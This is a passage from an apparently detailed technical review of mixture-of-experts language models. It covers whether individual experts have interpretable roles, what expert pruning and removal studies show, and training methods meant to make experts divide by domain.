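To describe the other experts, researchers need to know what the hidden state contains. A hidden state in gpt-oss-20b has nearly 3,000 numbers, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning. This is because language models appear to represent many more patterns than there are numbers in the hidden state, by combining the same numbers in different ways. Lasy and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into simpler parts.

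A sparse autoencoder turns the hidden state x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁, W₂, b and c to reduce ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error in the rebuilt hidden state. For gpt-oss-20b, z has 131,072 entries, and about 64 or 128 are active on a token, depending on the version. With so few active at once, an entry often responds to one recognisable pattern, called a feature. One entry in layer 12 responds to the names of electronic components, such as "diode" and "resistor".

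Language has far more such narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Lasy and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that an expert's topics are more likely to be unrelated than to belong to one field, as anatomy, diseases and surgery belong to medicine.

The first reason is interference. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so an expert that handled both would have to do two similar computations at once with the same weights, and each could disturb the other. Bruises and diodes rarely come up together, so an expert can handle both with less interference. The second reason is load balancing over small batches, which spreads the tokens of one document across all the experts. Lasy and colleagues did not test either reason directly, but Roller and colleagues' results with fixed tables fit the argument about interference. Their model predicted worse when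 the table assigned similar tokens to the same expert than when it separated them.

To find out how mixed the roles are, Lasy and colleagues took four steps:

1. For each expert, they found the 20 features that did most to bring it into the top k. They estimated how far removing a feature would lower the expert's score, compared with the score it had to beat. No feature could belong to more than one expert.
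2. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it.
3. A program sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters with similar meanings.
4. They counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

If every expert had a single domain, each expert's features would fall into 1 cluster. If features were assigned at random to 50 equally large clusters, they would fall into an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6. The actual average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus more closely related than random ones, but these averages are only about a third of the way from chance to a single domain.

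The prediction of 1 is very strict, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. The chance figure of 16.6 is probably too high, because random features would fall into fewer clusters if the clusters differed in size. The experts may therefore be less coherent than the comparison with chance suggests. The count also covers only the deepest layer tested in each model.

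For example, the description of one of the 32 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b mixes items that no single subject covers. It includes words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), electronic components, the endings of brand names, and the punctuation of code, formulas and legal citations.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated Mixtral's test by subject on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For most pairs of expert and source, the source supplied about the same share of the expert's tokens as of the whole collection. A few experts received a much larger share from sources such as GitHub or arXiv. This doesn't make them code or science experts. If a source makes up 2% of the collection, an expert that receives four times that share from it still gets 92% of its tokens from other sources.

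### How well words can describe an expert

The researchers then tested whether a written description can predict when an expert runs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the descriptions. For 45 features per expert, it saw examples where the router chose the expert and examples where the same feature was active but the router did not choose it. GPT-5.6 Luna then received the description and 100 new passages with certain tokens highlighted. The expert had processed the highlighted tokens in 15 of the passages and had not run at all in the other 85.

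| How the prediction was made | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict that the expert ran | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description based on features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The scores are F1 averages. On gpt-oss-20b, one version of the descriptions matched 64% of the passages where the expert ran, and 47% of its matches were correct. That means it matched about 10 of the 15 passages where the expert ran and about 11 of the 85 others.

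Features account for less than half of the improvement from 0.30 to 0.49, since a description that a language model wrote from whole passages, without any features, scored 0.42. The rest came from having a language model write a description. The test may also be easier than real use. The 85 negative passages contained no token that went to the expert, but in ordinary text, an observer would have to tell which tokens within the same passage went to it. The scoring model's judgments seem reasonable, since they matched people's on 86% of a sample of 150 examples, while two people's judgments matched each other on 81%.

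Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are more pessimistic about describing experts, concluding that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is unsolved even for dense models. But the router uses only part of the hidden state, and explaining that part is a smaller task than explaining the whole. In gpt-oss-20b, a router with 32 lists can respond to at most 32 directions out of nearly 3,000. Many features contribute to each of these directions, which helps explain why the experts' roles look so mixed.

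The features also predict routing well when a program uses them directly, with an F1 of 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for the token alone. Security researchers cited by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick treat routing as a possible leak of private information, because a record of which experts ran can reveal what a user asked. Routing thus carries a lot of information about a text, but that information is hard to describe in a few words.

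Subject names therefore do badly on the nameable test in the models that researchers have examined most closely. Lists of common tokens do slightly better than always guessing yes. Descriptions with several parts do considerably better, but they are long. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to a description and only about 0.03 to its score. An observer could look up one expert's description, but would struggle to use the descriptions of all the experts that run on a token across all layers.

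Whether routing counts as stable depends on what has to stay the same, but a router's preferences settle early in training. *OLMoE* compares expert choices during training with those of the finished model. After 40% of training, up to about 80% of the choices matched, compared with 12.5% for random routing. OpenMoE's choices for particular tokens hardly changed, even after its developers cut the share of code in the training data from about half to a fifth and changed the training task. They suggest that once an expert learns to handle a token, it handles that token so much better than the others do that training keeps sending the token to it.

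Early preferences can cause problems with text that differs from the training data. When OpenMoE processed conversations and multilingual text, its popular experts reached their capacity limits, so later tokens often went unprocessed. Fine-tuning the model on conversations did not fix this.

An expert's role can change from one text to another even after its preferences have settled. The router's weights are fixed after training, but the hidden states it receives depend on the context. A role defined by a word, such as "handles 'apple'", may therefore not apply in a new context. A role defined by features might be more stable, because features already take context into account. Lasy and colleagues tested their descriptions on new passages, but these came from the same general collection they had used to write the descriptions. A stronger test would apply the same descriptions to other languages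 and to long answers that the model writes itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routing during such answers can change in ways the prompt does not predict.

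## What single experts compute, and what is lost when they are removed

The router chooses which experts run on a token, but how much each one changes the token's hidden state also depends on the size of the expert's output. Expert i contributes its output Eᵢ(h) multiplied by its router weight gᵢ, so its contribution has length gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖. Suppose a layer runs two experts. Expert 1 has a weight of 0.7 and an output of length 0.5, so its contribution has length 0.35. Expert 2 has a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 4, so its contribution has length 1.2. Ranking the experts by router weight would put expert 1 first, although expert 2 moves the hidden state more than three times as far.

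In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that experts with high router weights can have small outputs. They also point out that the total change to the hidden state can't be larger than the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. It can be much smaller, because contributions in different directions partly cancel. Even a large contribution may therefore have little effect, and the only direct way to find out is to remove the expert.

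### Chosen experts that add little

Dai and colleagues ran their DeepSeekMoE model with fewer routed experts than it used in training. With four per token instead of seven, it still predicted text about as well as the GShard design, which had a loss of 1.867. Using all seven lowered the loss by only about 0.06.

The router's weights are also a poor guide to which of the chosen experts helps most. *Beyond Routing* (2026) tested this on the last mixture layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which runs six routed experts per token. The researchers gave all of the routed weight to one of the six chosen experts, trying each in turn. The most helpful expert was the router's first choice in only 7 of 48 text examples, when picking at random would give 8 on average. The sample is small, and the researchers needed the correct next token to identify the best expert. But a strong link between router weight and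 usefulness would probably have been visible.

Which group of experts is chosen matters far more than the weights within the group. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares four ways of running eight experts per token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 256 experts per layer.

| How the layer picks and weights eight experts | Perplexity, Wikipedia text | Perplexity, code |
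|---|---|---|
| Router's choice and router's weights | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Router's choice, equal weights | 9.95 | 3.11 |
| Random draw that favours high scores | 27.22 | 6.09 |
| Completely random draw | 117.39 | 18.69 |

The router in this model finds a useful group of experts, but that doesn't tell an observer what any one of them contributes.

### Looking for concepts in single neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers in a feed-forward block's middle list. In dense models, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) asked whether neurons in a mixture's experts are easier to interpret, using six mixtures, six dense models and 58 concepts. The concepts included parts of speech, superscripts in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), function calls in code and capitalized words.

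For each concept, the test worked like this:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. In a mixture, keep only the tokens that the router sent to the expert being tested.
3. Find the k neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and other tokens.
4. Train a simple classifier that can use only those k neurons, and score it on a quarter of the tokens that it did not train on.
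5. Repeat this for every layer, and for every expert in a mixture, and report the best score.

A classifier limited to one neuron (k = 1) can do well only if that neuron tracks the concept. Classifiers on mixtures often reached nearly their best F1 score with one neuron, while those on dense models usually needed more. The gap between the two kinds of model was largest at k = 1. Herbst and colleagues also found it between OLMoE-1B-7B and OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters, so total size alone can't explain it.

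Models that ran a smaller share of their experts tended to score higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards single concepts, and suggest that models may become easier to interpret as they become sparser.

### Whether the test favours mixtures

Taking the best score gives a mixture many more chances to do well. The table shows how many separate blocks the researchers could choose from and roughly how many test tokens each had after step 2. Both are calculated from the models' layouts.

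| Model | Blocks to choose from | Average test tokens per block |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 256 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 |

Small test sets give noisy scores, so the best score among many blocks is usually too high. If every block's classifier were really right 80% of the time, then by chance alone the best of OLMoE's 1,024 experts would appear to be right about 90% of the time, and the best of OLMo's 32 blocks about 82%. These figures assume that the same tokens are used both to pick the best block and to report its score. The bias also grows from Mixtral to OLMoE to Qwen3, so it could produce part of the trend with sparser routing.

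Step 2 can favour mixtures too. The 5,000 tokens are evenly balanced, but the tokens that reach one expert may not be. If 90% of them are punctuation, a classifier that labels every token as punctuation has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced tokens. The neuron's score would then reflect sorting that the router had already done. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they filter deliberately to study what happens within an expert.

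Their results do support the practical claim that someone who knows which expert a token went to can often recognise a concept from one of that expert's neurons. To show that sparse training makes the neurons themselves simpler, researchers would need to choose from as many groups of neurons in dense models as in sparse ones, balance the tokens after filtering, and report scores on tokens that weren't used to make the choice.

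### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, about 1,100 experts. They ran the models on short pieces of text totalling 2 million tokens. For each expert, they kept the 40 pieces that contained its largest contributions, measured by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(h)‖. A language model received 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model judged whether the description fitted 10 other pieces from the same expert and 10 from other experts in the layer.

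Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B were above 0.9. Always answering yes would score 0.67. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform small operations, such as completing a phrase or closing a bracket. They call them fine-grained task experts, as opposed to subject specialists or simple processors of individual words.

To study three OLMoE experts more closely, they sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and measured how much each expert's tokens differed from the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The input score covers the tokens the router sends to the expert, and the output score covers the tokens the expert makes more likely. The table gives scores for 10 broad clusters and for 5,000 narrow ones.

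| Label | Label's F1 | Input score, broad and narrow | Output score, broad and narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes brackets in LaTeX formulas | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.05, 0.35 |
| Predicts terms from role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.42 |
| Names from non-Western cultures | 0.88 | 0.11, 0.18 | 0.03, 0.13 |

The first two experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but raise the probability of a narrow set. The role-playing expert mostly receives words such as "and", "of" and "into". When these appear in a discussion of games, it makes words such as "raid" and "dungeon" more likely. Someone who looked only at the tokens it receives would miss this role.

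The third expert's label scored well but was misleading. The expert responded to letter sequences such as "iy" and "az", which are common in the names the label describes. One of the examples contained the website name GuruFocus.

Other labels failed because they were too narrow. One was that an expert completes common abbreviations, which fitted the 11 of its 20 examples that contained "i.e.". But the expert also completed "An" to "Answers" and "j" to "jungle", and continued file paths and web addresses.

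To test whether the labelled experts affect predictions, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should run on "the" and make "room" more likely. They calculated how much each expert's output directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any expert that runs and raises the target word's score at all will be in the top eight.

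The control sentences are also weak evidence. The router skipped the labelled expert in 80% of them, but it skips an average OLMoE expert on 87.5% of all tokens. The router consistently picked these experts on sentences written from their labels alone, which is stronger evidence. The calculation doesn't show what the model would do without these experts, since other experts might make the same word more likely.

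### Why experts look coherent in one study and mixed in another

These results seem to conflict with *RouterInterp*, in which Lasy and colleagues found that many unrelated features lead the router to select the same expert. But that study described experts by the features that led the router to select them, while Herbst and colleagues looked at when each expert's output was largest.

Both descriptions can be true of the same expert. Suppose an expert processes 1,000 tokens. Its contribution has size 0.1 on 950 tokens of many kinds, and size 4 on 50 tokens inside LaTeX formulas. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" describes 5% of the tokens the expert receives but 68% of its total output (200 out of 295). Nobody has published how much of a real expert's output its label accounts for. Herbst and colleagues kept 40 extreme examples of text for each expert, which is a tiny sample because an average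 OLMoE expert would have processed about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens.

The two sets of scores are also less different than they appear. Half of the examples in Herbst and colleagues' test were positive, compared with 15 out of 100 in *RouterInterp*. A description that matches 80% of the positive examples and wrongly matches 20% of the others would have an F1 of 0.80 in the first test and 0.55 in the second. Descriptions of OLMoE's experts averaged 0.60 in *RouterInterp*, so the different shares of positive examples could explain much of the gap.

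A study of neurons helps explain how experts can be mixed and still differ by subject. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues divide an expert's output into the contributions of its neurons. They score each neuron on a collection of text with

importance = ‖w‖ × √(Σₜ (g(t) a(t))²)

Here a(t) is the neuron's activity on token t, g(t) is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, and w is the list of numbers the neuron adds to the output when its activity is 1. So a neuron scores highly only if the router uses its expert, the neuron is active, and its effect on the output is large.

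One study selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for nine kinds of text, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. Across six models, two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%. Format also mattered, as multiple-choice questions and free-form text in the same category shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

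Between 13% and 23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons important for only one kind of text. The router also sent more tokens of that kind to these experts. But most of them held important neurons for other subjects too, so a subject can have identifiable neurons in a model without having experts of its own. The importance scores measure the size of each neuron's contribution, but Zhou and colleagues also switched off a domain's top neurons and report that models rely on them.

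### Keeping only the experts that a domain uses

Developers prune, or remove, experts mainly to save memory. Pruning is also a version of the contained test, because it shows whether the remaining experts are enough for a task.

Dong and colleagues pruned two large DeepSeek models, R1 and V3-0324, which have 256 routed experts per layer. Their method, EASY-EP, needs only 25 example problems from a domain, together with the model's own answers. It scores each expert with

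score = Σₜ gᵢ(t)‖Eᵢ(t)‖ × (1 − s(t))

where s(t) is the similarity of the token's hidden state before and after the routed experts have run. Tokens that the experts barely change therefore count for little. The table shows average scores on eight tests in mathematics, code, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer. The researchers pruned the models separately for each domain.

| How they chose the experts to keep | R1, 128 kept | R1, 64 kept | V3-0324, 128 kept | V3-0324, 64 kept |
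|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 17.4 | 3.3 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| How often the expert ran | 31.6 | 2.6 | 51.4 | 31.7 |
| Total router weight | 56.5 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 37.7 |
| EASY-EP | 66.6 | 45.2 | 54.1 | 49.2 |

The full models scored 67.2 and 54.1, so half of the experts were enough for almost the same performance. The comparison also confirms that how strongly the router selects an expert differs from how much the expert contributes. With 64 experts kept, R1 scored 2.7 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when the experts were chosen by router weight alone. It scored 65.3 when the weight was multiplied by the size of the output, and 72.8 with the full method. Adjusting for how much each token changed, without using the output size, gave 70.0.

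Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, repeated the exercise for programming with two smaller models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Removing half of Qwen's experts barely changed its score on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, which went from 0.890 to 0.896. On MBPP+, a broader set, the score fell from 0.772 to 0.728. Perplexity on general conversation rose from 5.2 to 12.0. Gemma's scores on the two sets did not change significantly under its best selection rule, but a different rule worked best for Qwen.

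In these pruned models, the remaining experts contain mathematics or code only in a weak sense. Half of all experts remain, which is a very large group, and so do the parts of the model that always run. The remaining experts are also not specific to the domain they were kept for. R1 pruned for mathematics still scored 46.1 on a programming test, compared with 63.3 for the full model.

In one test, Jha selected experts more specific to code by ranking them on how much more they contributed on code than on general text. Keeping only the top half cut Qwen's HumanEval+ score to 0.201, lower than the 0.311 from keeping a random half. Writing code also depends on experts that contribute a lot to every kind of text, and this ranking had removed them.

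A group of experts may also specialize in one use of a subject, such as solving mathematics problems, rather than in the subject as a whole. Dong and colleagues found that four sets of competition mathematics problems led them to choose mostly the same 128 experts, with overlaps above 84%, compared with 50% expected by chance. But when they chose experts using ordinary training text about mathematics instead of worked answers, R1's score on AIME 2024 fell from 79.2 to 29.3. When they used general web text, it fell to zero.

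### Why some pruned models collapse

Other studies report serious damage after removing far fewer experts. When He, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the 25% of experts that ran least in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, performance fell by more than 10% (*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*). They conclude that rarely used experts hold knowledge that the others lack.

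Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of test used. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed a quarter of the experts from three small models and replaced each with its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5–65% of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at most 17% on programming. Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which requires one good choice, a long solution can fail at any step.

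The same damage may not show up in perplexity. When Jha removed a random half of Qwen's experts, its perplexity on code improved from 5.38 to 4.82, but its HumanEval+ score fell by 58 points. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that is already correct, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Dong and colleagues suspect that long answers also explain why pruning harmed R1, which reasons at length before answering, more than V3-0324.

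The text used to choose the experts matters just as much. When Ali and colleagues chose experts with general text, OLMoE lost most of its ability on GSM8K. When they used mathematics text, removing half of the experts left 97% of the original score (44.3 compared with 45.5). In *Training-Free Halving*, the 128 experts ranked highest on code received 81.3% of the router's weight on code, while those ranked highest on Wikipedia text received only 38.0% of it. The two groups shared 58 experts, slightly fewer than the 64 expected by chance.

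Removing half of the experts works partly because many remain. When Jha kept only a quarter, Qwen's HumanEval+ score fell to 0.787. The problems it now failed had relied on the deleted experts only slightly more than the ones it still solved. Jha interprets this as a general loss of capacity rather than the loss of particular experts that those problems needed.

Larger models also seem to lose less performance when experts are removed. Dong and colleagues chose one set of 128 experts for all their domains together, and R1 still averaged 61.5, while V3-0324 scored slightly above its full version. He and colleagues saw larger losses in much smaller models, even though they kept more experts. But no one has varied size alone, and results differ even within one model family. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss models could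 lose about half their experts and still match their original scores, and that the pattern was similar in every subject. This could mean that the experts are redundant rather than divided by subject. However, the researchers caution that they used broad text to choose which experts to keep, which favours experts that are useful across many subjects.

A few experts can also matter out of proportion to their number. Ali and colleagues trace one selection rule's failure on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single expert that it wrongly removed. In the same model, Wang, Xu and colleagues studied the "standing committee", a small group of experts that serves every subject, by switching it off in one layer at a time. Switching it off in any of the first three layers or the ninth cut correct answers on MMLU from 39% to between 11% and 19%. Responses with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%, so the model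 had lost a general ability rather than knowledge of a subject.

Some of that loss may have occurred because the researchers scaled up the weights of the remaining experts to compensate after switching off the committee. Ali and colleagues found that this scaling lowers accuracy in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, whose chosen experts' weights did not have to add up to one during training. The drop was 0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the share of experts removed.

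### Removing only what one domain uses

To test whether a domain's experts are separable, researchers have to remove them and see what else suffers. Dong and colleagues ranked R1's experts by router weight on mathematics, science and code, then removed those in the top 128 for one domain but not the other two.

| Experts removed | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA) | Code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
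| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Only used for mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Only used for science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Only used for code | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing a domain's experts lowered the model's score most in that domain, and no other score fell by more than 2.3 points. This is some of the best evidence that a standard model's experts specialize by domain at all. But the model kept 83–88% of its score in the affected domain, because experts that serve several domains remained. A developer therefore couldn't delete most of a skill this way. The comparison covered only three domains, so the removed experts may also have been important for others, such as medicine or poetry.

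Measuring each expert's effect separately is difficult. Jha tried it on Qwen with 2,000 pairs of runs, switching off a random half of the experts in the first run of each pair and the other half in the second. Two lists of the 64 most important experts per layer, each based on a different half of the data, shared 16.7 experts on average, compared with 16.0 expected by chance.

Bandarkar and colleagues had more success with individual facts. They asked two models the same factual questions in up to 42 languages. A model often answers a question correctly in some languages but not in others, so they looked for experts that it used more when it answered correctly. They left out the first and last layers and the generalists, and identified at most 25 of about 6,000 experts for each question. Then they switched those experts off and asked the question again. The table shows the share of previously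 correct answers that became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those identified for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those identified for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number chosen at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The harm was quite specific, since removing the experts identified for one question hurt answers to another question little more than removing random experts did. This result comes closer to showing that knowledge is separable than the results for whole subjects do, but it applies to single facts. Most of the experts identified for a question were unique to that question and spread across many layers, so they don't form a "history" or "biology" group.

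More than half of the correct answers also stayed correct. Switching experts off sometimes corrected a wrong answer, which suggests that the models can retrieve the same fact in another way. Facts that a model knew in more than 80% of the languages were especially hard to remove, and the method can't be used on facts the model knows in all of them.

The identified experts were not enough to produce the answer either. Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried raising the router's scores for these experts so that they would run more often, but this did not help. They suggest that the experts need information that earlier layers must first add to the hidden state.

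## Training models so that experts divide by domain

The standard models in the previous sections were trained only to predict text and balance the load across experts, so any division by subject was a by-product. Several groups have instead made that division a goal of training. Their methods differ mainly in whether the boundaries between domains come from labels that people give the data, an extra term in the training objective, or the breaks between documents.

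### Experts with assigned domains

The simplest way to get a medical expert is to train one expert on medical text alone, much as Hampshire and Waibel assigned each speaker an expert in advance. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained one expert for each of eight sources of text: newswire, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news sites, Reddit comments and product reviews. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight experts. During training, a document's source determined which expert processed all of its tokens, so the model needed no learned router. It also needed no load balancing, because each source supplied the same amount of text.

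The table gives average perplexity on the eight sources. The column headings are the sizes of the dense models, which used the same amount of computation in training.

| Model | 125 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 19.9 | 13.6 |
| Dense, with the source named at the start of the text | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| DEMix, one expert chosen by source | 18.4 | 13.8 |
| DEMix, several experts mixed | 17.8 | 13.4 |

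Separate experts helped the small model a lot, but at the larger size even the mixed version did no better than a dense model given the name of the source. Results also varied widely between sources. Compared with a dense model trained on the sources in their natural proportions, choosing one expert by source lowered perplexity on product reviews from 14.0 to 12.6 but raised it on Reddit from 28.4 to 30.6. Gururangan and colleagues explain that Reddit and news sites benefit from shared weights because they overlap with other sources, and they call a fixed notion of domain "too rigid".

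Their remedy was to estimate, at each token, how likely each source is given the text so far:

P(source j | text) ∝ P(text | source j) × P(source j)

The first factor on the right is how well expert j has predicted the text up to that point, and the second comes from a sample of similar text. The model then weights the experts by these probabilities. It assigned Reddit text probabilities of about 80% for Reddit, 11% for web pages and 8% for news, and mixing the experts this way lowered perplexity on that text to 28.1. But the model has to run every expert to compare them, so it loses the reduction in computation that a sparse mixture provides.

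Experts with assigned domains are easy to add and remove. To add one, Gururangan and colleagues copied the closest existing expert and trained the copy on the new domain with everything else frozen. Adding eight experts lowered the larger model's perplexity on eight new sources from 17.0 to 12.5 without changing its perplexity on the old ones.

Gururangan and colleagues tested removal on the small model. Switching off a source's expert raised the average perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of a model retrained without the source. The ability mostly disappeared, which is good evidence for half of the separable test, but the comparison doesn't measure harm to the other seven sources. They also warn that the attention blocks learned from all eight sources, so switching off an expert can't guarantee that the model has forgotten anything.

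### When the names stop fitting

A label on the training data describes what an expert learned from. It doesn't have to describe when the expert runs, as a method from Meta shows. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, started from Llama 2 7B, a dense model, and took three steps:

1. *Branch.* Make three copies of the model.
2. *Train.* Train one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between them.
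3. *Mix.* Use the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original as four experts in each layer, and average all the other weights. Then train the combined model on all the data, with a learned router that runs two experts per token.

The combined model scored 27.4 on mathematics and 34.0 on code, compared with 8.6 and 16.8 for Llama 2 7B. It also avoided the separate copies' losses. The mathematics copy, for example, had fallen from 58.5 to 37.1 on TriviaQA, while the combined model did better than the original on factual questions overall.

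But the assigned domains accounted for little of this. A mixture that started from four identical copies of Llama 2 7B and trained for about as much computing time averaged 47.3 over all the tests, compared with 47.9 for Branch-Train-MiX. Training the copies separately helped mainly because the machines spent less time communicating, so they could process more than twice as much text.

The experts' names no longer reliably indicated which tasks they handled once the router could choose freely. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert heavily for every kind of task and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used expert for both code and mathematics. School mathematics problems went mostly to the code expert and the original Llama blocks, while harder competition problems went more often to the mathematics expert. Freezing the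 experts during the last stage, in a version without load balancing, barely changed the scores. An expert can therefore keep what it learned in its named domain while the router uses it for other tasks.

### Combining experts without shared data

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this joint stage and lets organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters, and builds a small mixture of two experts that both begin as copies of the public feed-forward blocks. The owner trains one copy on its own data and keeps the other copy and the attention blocks frozen. Because every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, the new experts also work with each other when combined. The combined model averaged 46.7 on a set of tests, compared with 38.8 for a version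 whose experts were not trained this way.

The router is also built in pieces. Each new expert has its own list of numbers in the router, which starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, made by a separate model, and is then trained along with the expert. Shi and colleagues stack these lists to form the full router. Because each new expert was trained alongside only the public expert, not the other owners' experts, they also lower its score by a fixed amount so that the router doesn't choose it too readily.

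They tried this with seven domains that stood in for private data.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Writing news | Writing poems | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Public model after further training on the matching domain | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 67.5 | varies by domain |
| FlexOlmo | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 52.4 |

FlexOlmo keeps most of each specialist's skill in a single model. One drawback is the computation it needs, since it runs four of its eight experts on each token and uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison with four experts, its average score was 47.8. A mixture trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with about twice FlexOlmo's training compute, and 46.3 with the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data.

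Of the methods that use labels, this one comes closest to dividing the experts in a way people can understand. Mathematics text tends to go to the mathematics expert, although the public expert also runs often. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. The removal is also more complete than in DEMix, because the owner's data never influenced any other weights.

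The method guarantees that an expert's data can be removed, but the model may keep the related ability. The public model, trained on web text without news articles, still scored 76.0 on writing news, only 4.7 points below FlexOlmo. If a publisher withdrew its articles, a developer could satisfy it by removing the news expert and would still have a model that writes news. Removing the mathematics expert would probably take away much more ability, since the public model scored only 8.2 on mathematics.

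All these methods need someone to decide what the domains are. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) object in *EMO* that domain labels for pretraining data can be ambiguous and hard to obtain, and that they build in human biases. A fixed list of domains also makes it harder to use the model for a domain outside the list.

### Rewarding structure in the training objective

One way to avoid labels is to reward the router for dividing the tokens clearly and let it find the division. *Mod-Squad* (2022) used a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. It rewarded the model when knowing the task said a lot about which experts would run, so it still needed to know the task. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, replaced tasks with tokens, which need no labels. Their term in the training objective is

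loss = −H(experts) + average of H(experts | token)

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero when one expert has all the weight. The first part of the loss rewards equal use of the experts over the whole batch, and the second rewards a confident choice for each token. The mutual information is the loss with its sign reversed. With two experts and two equally common tokens, the possibilities include these:

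| Weights for token A | Weights for token B | H(experts) | Average H(experts given token) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Only the router in the last row both uses the experts equally and makes clear choices. But the formula ignores what tokens A and B mean, so a router that assigned tokens to experts by the token's last letter could score as well as one that separated law from medicine.

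Shen and colleagues found that different domains in the Pile used more distinct experts in their model than in one trained with ST-MoE's balancing loss. Similar domains used similar experts. They did not separate the effect of subject from that of vocabulary, so this is limited evidence that people could name the experts by subject.

ModuleFormer also tested a version of containment by fine-tuning the model on Python code with the first part of the loss reversed, which rewards using fewer experts. Removing 40–50% of the parameters then did not lower the model's programming scores. Because the fine-tuning gathered the skill into fewer experts, the result is weaker evidence of how pretraining had divided the work. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than a standard mixture, and its performance fell sharply once they kept fewer than 40% of the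 experts.

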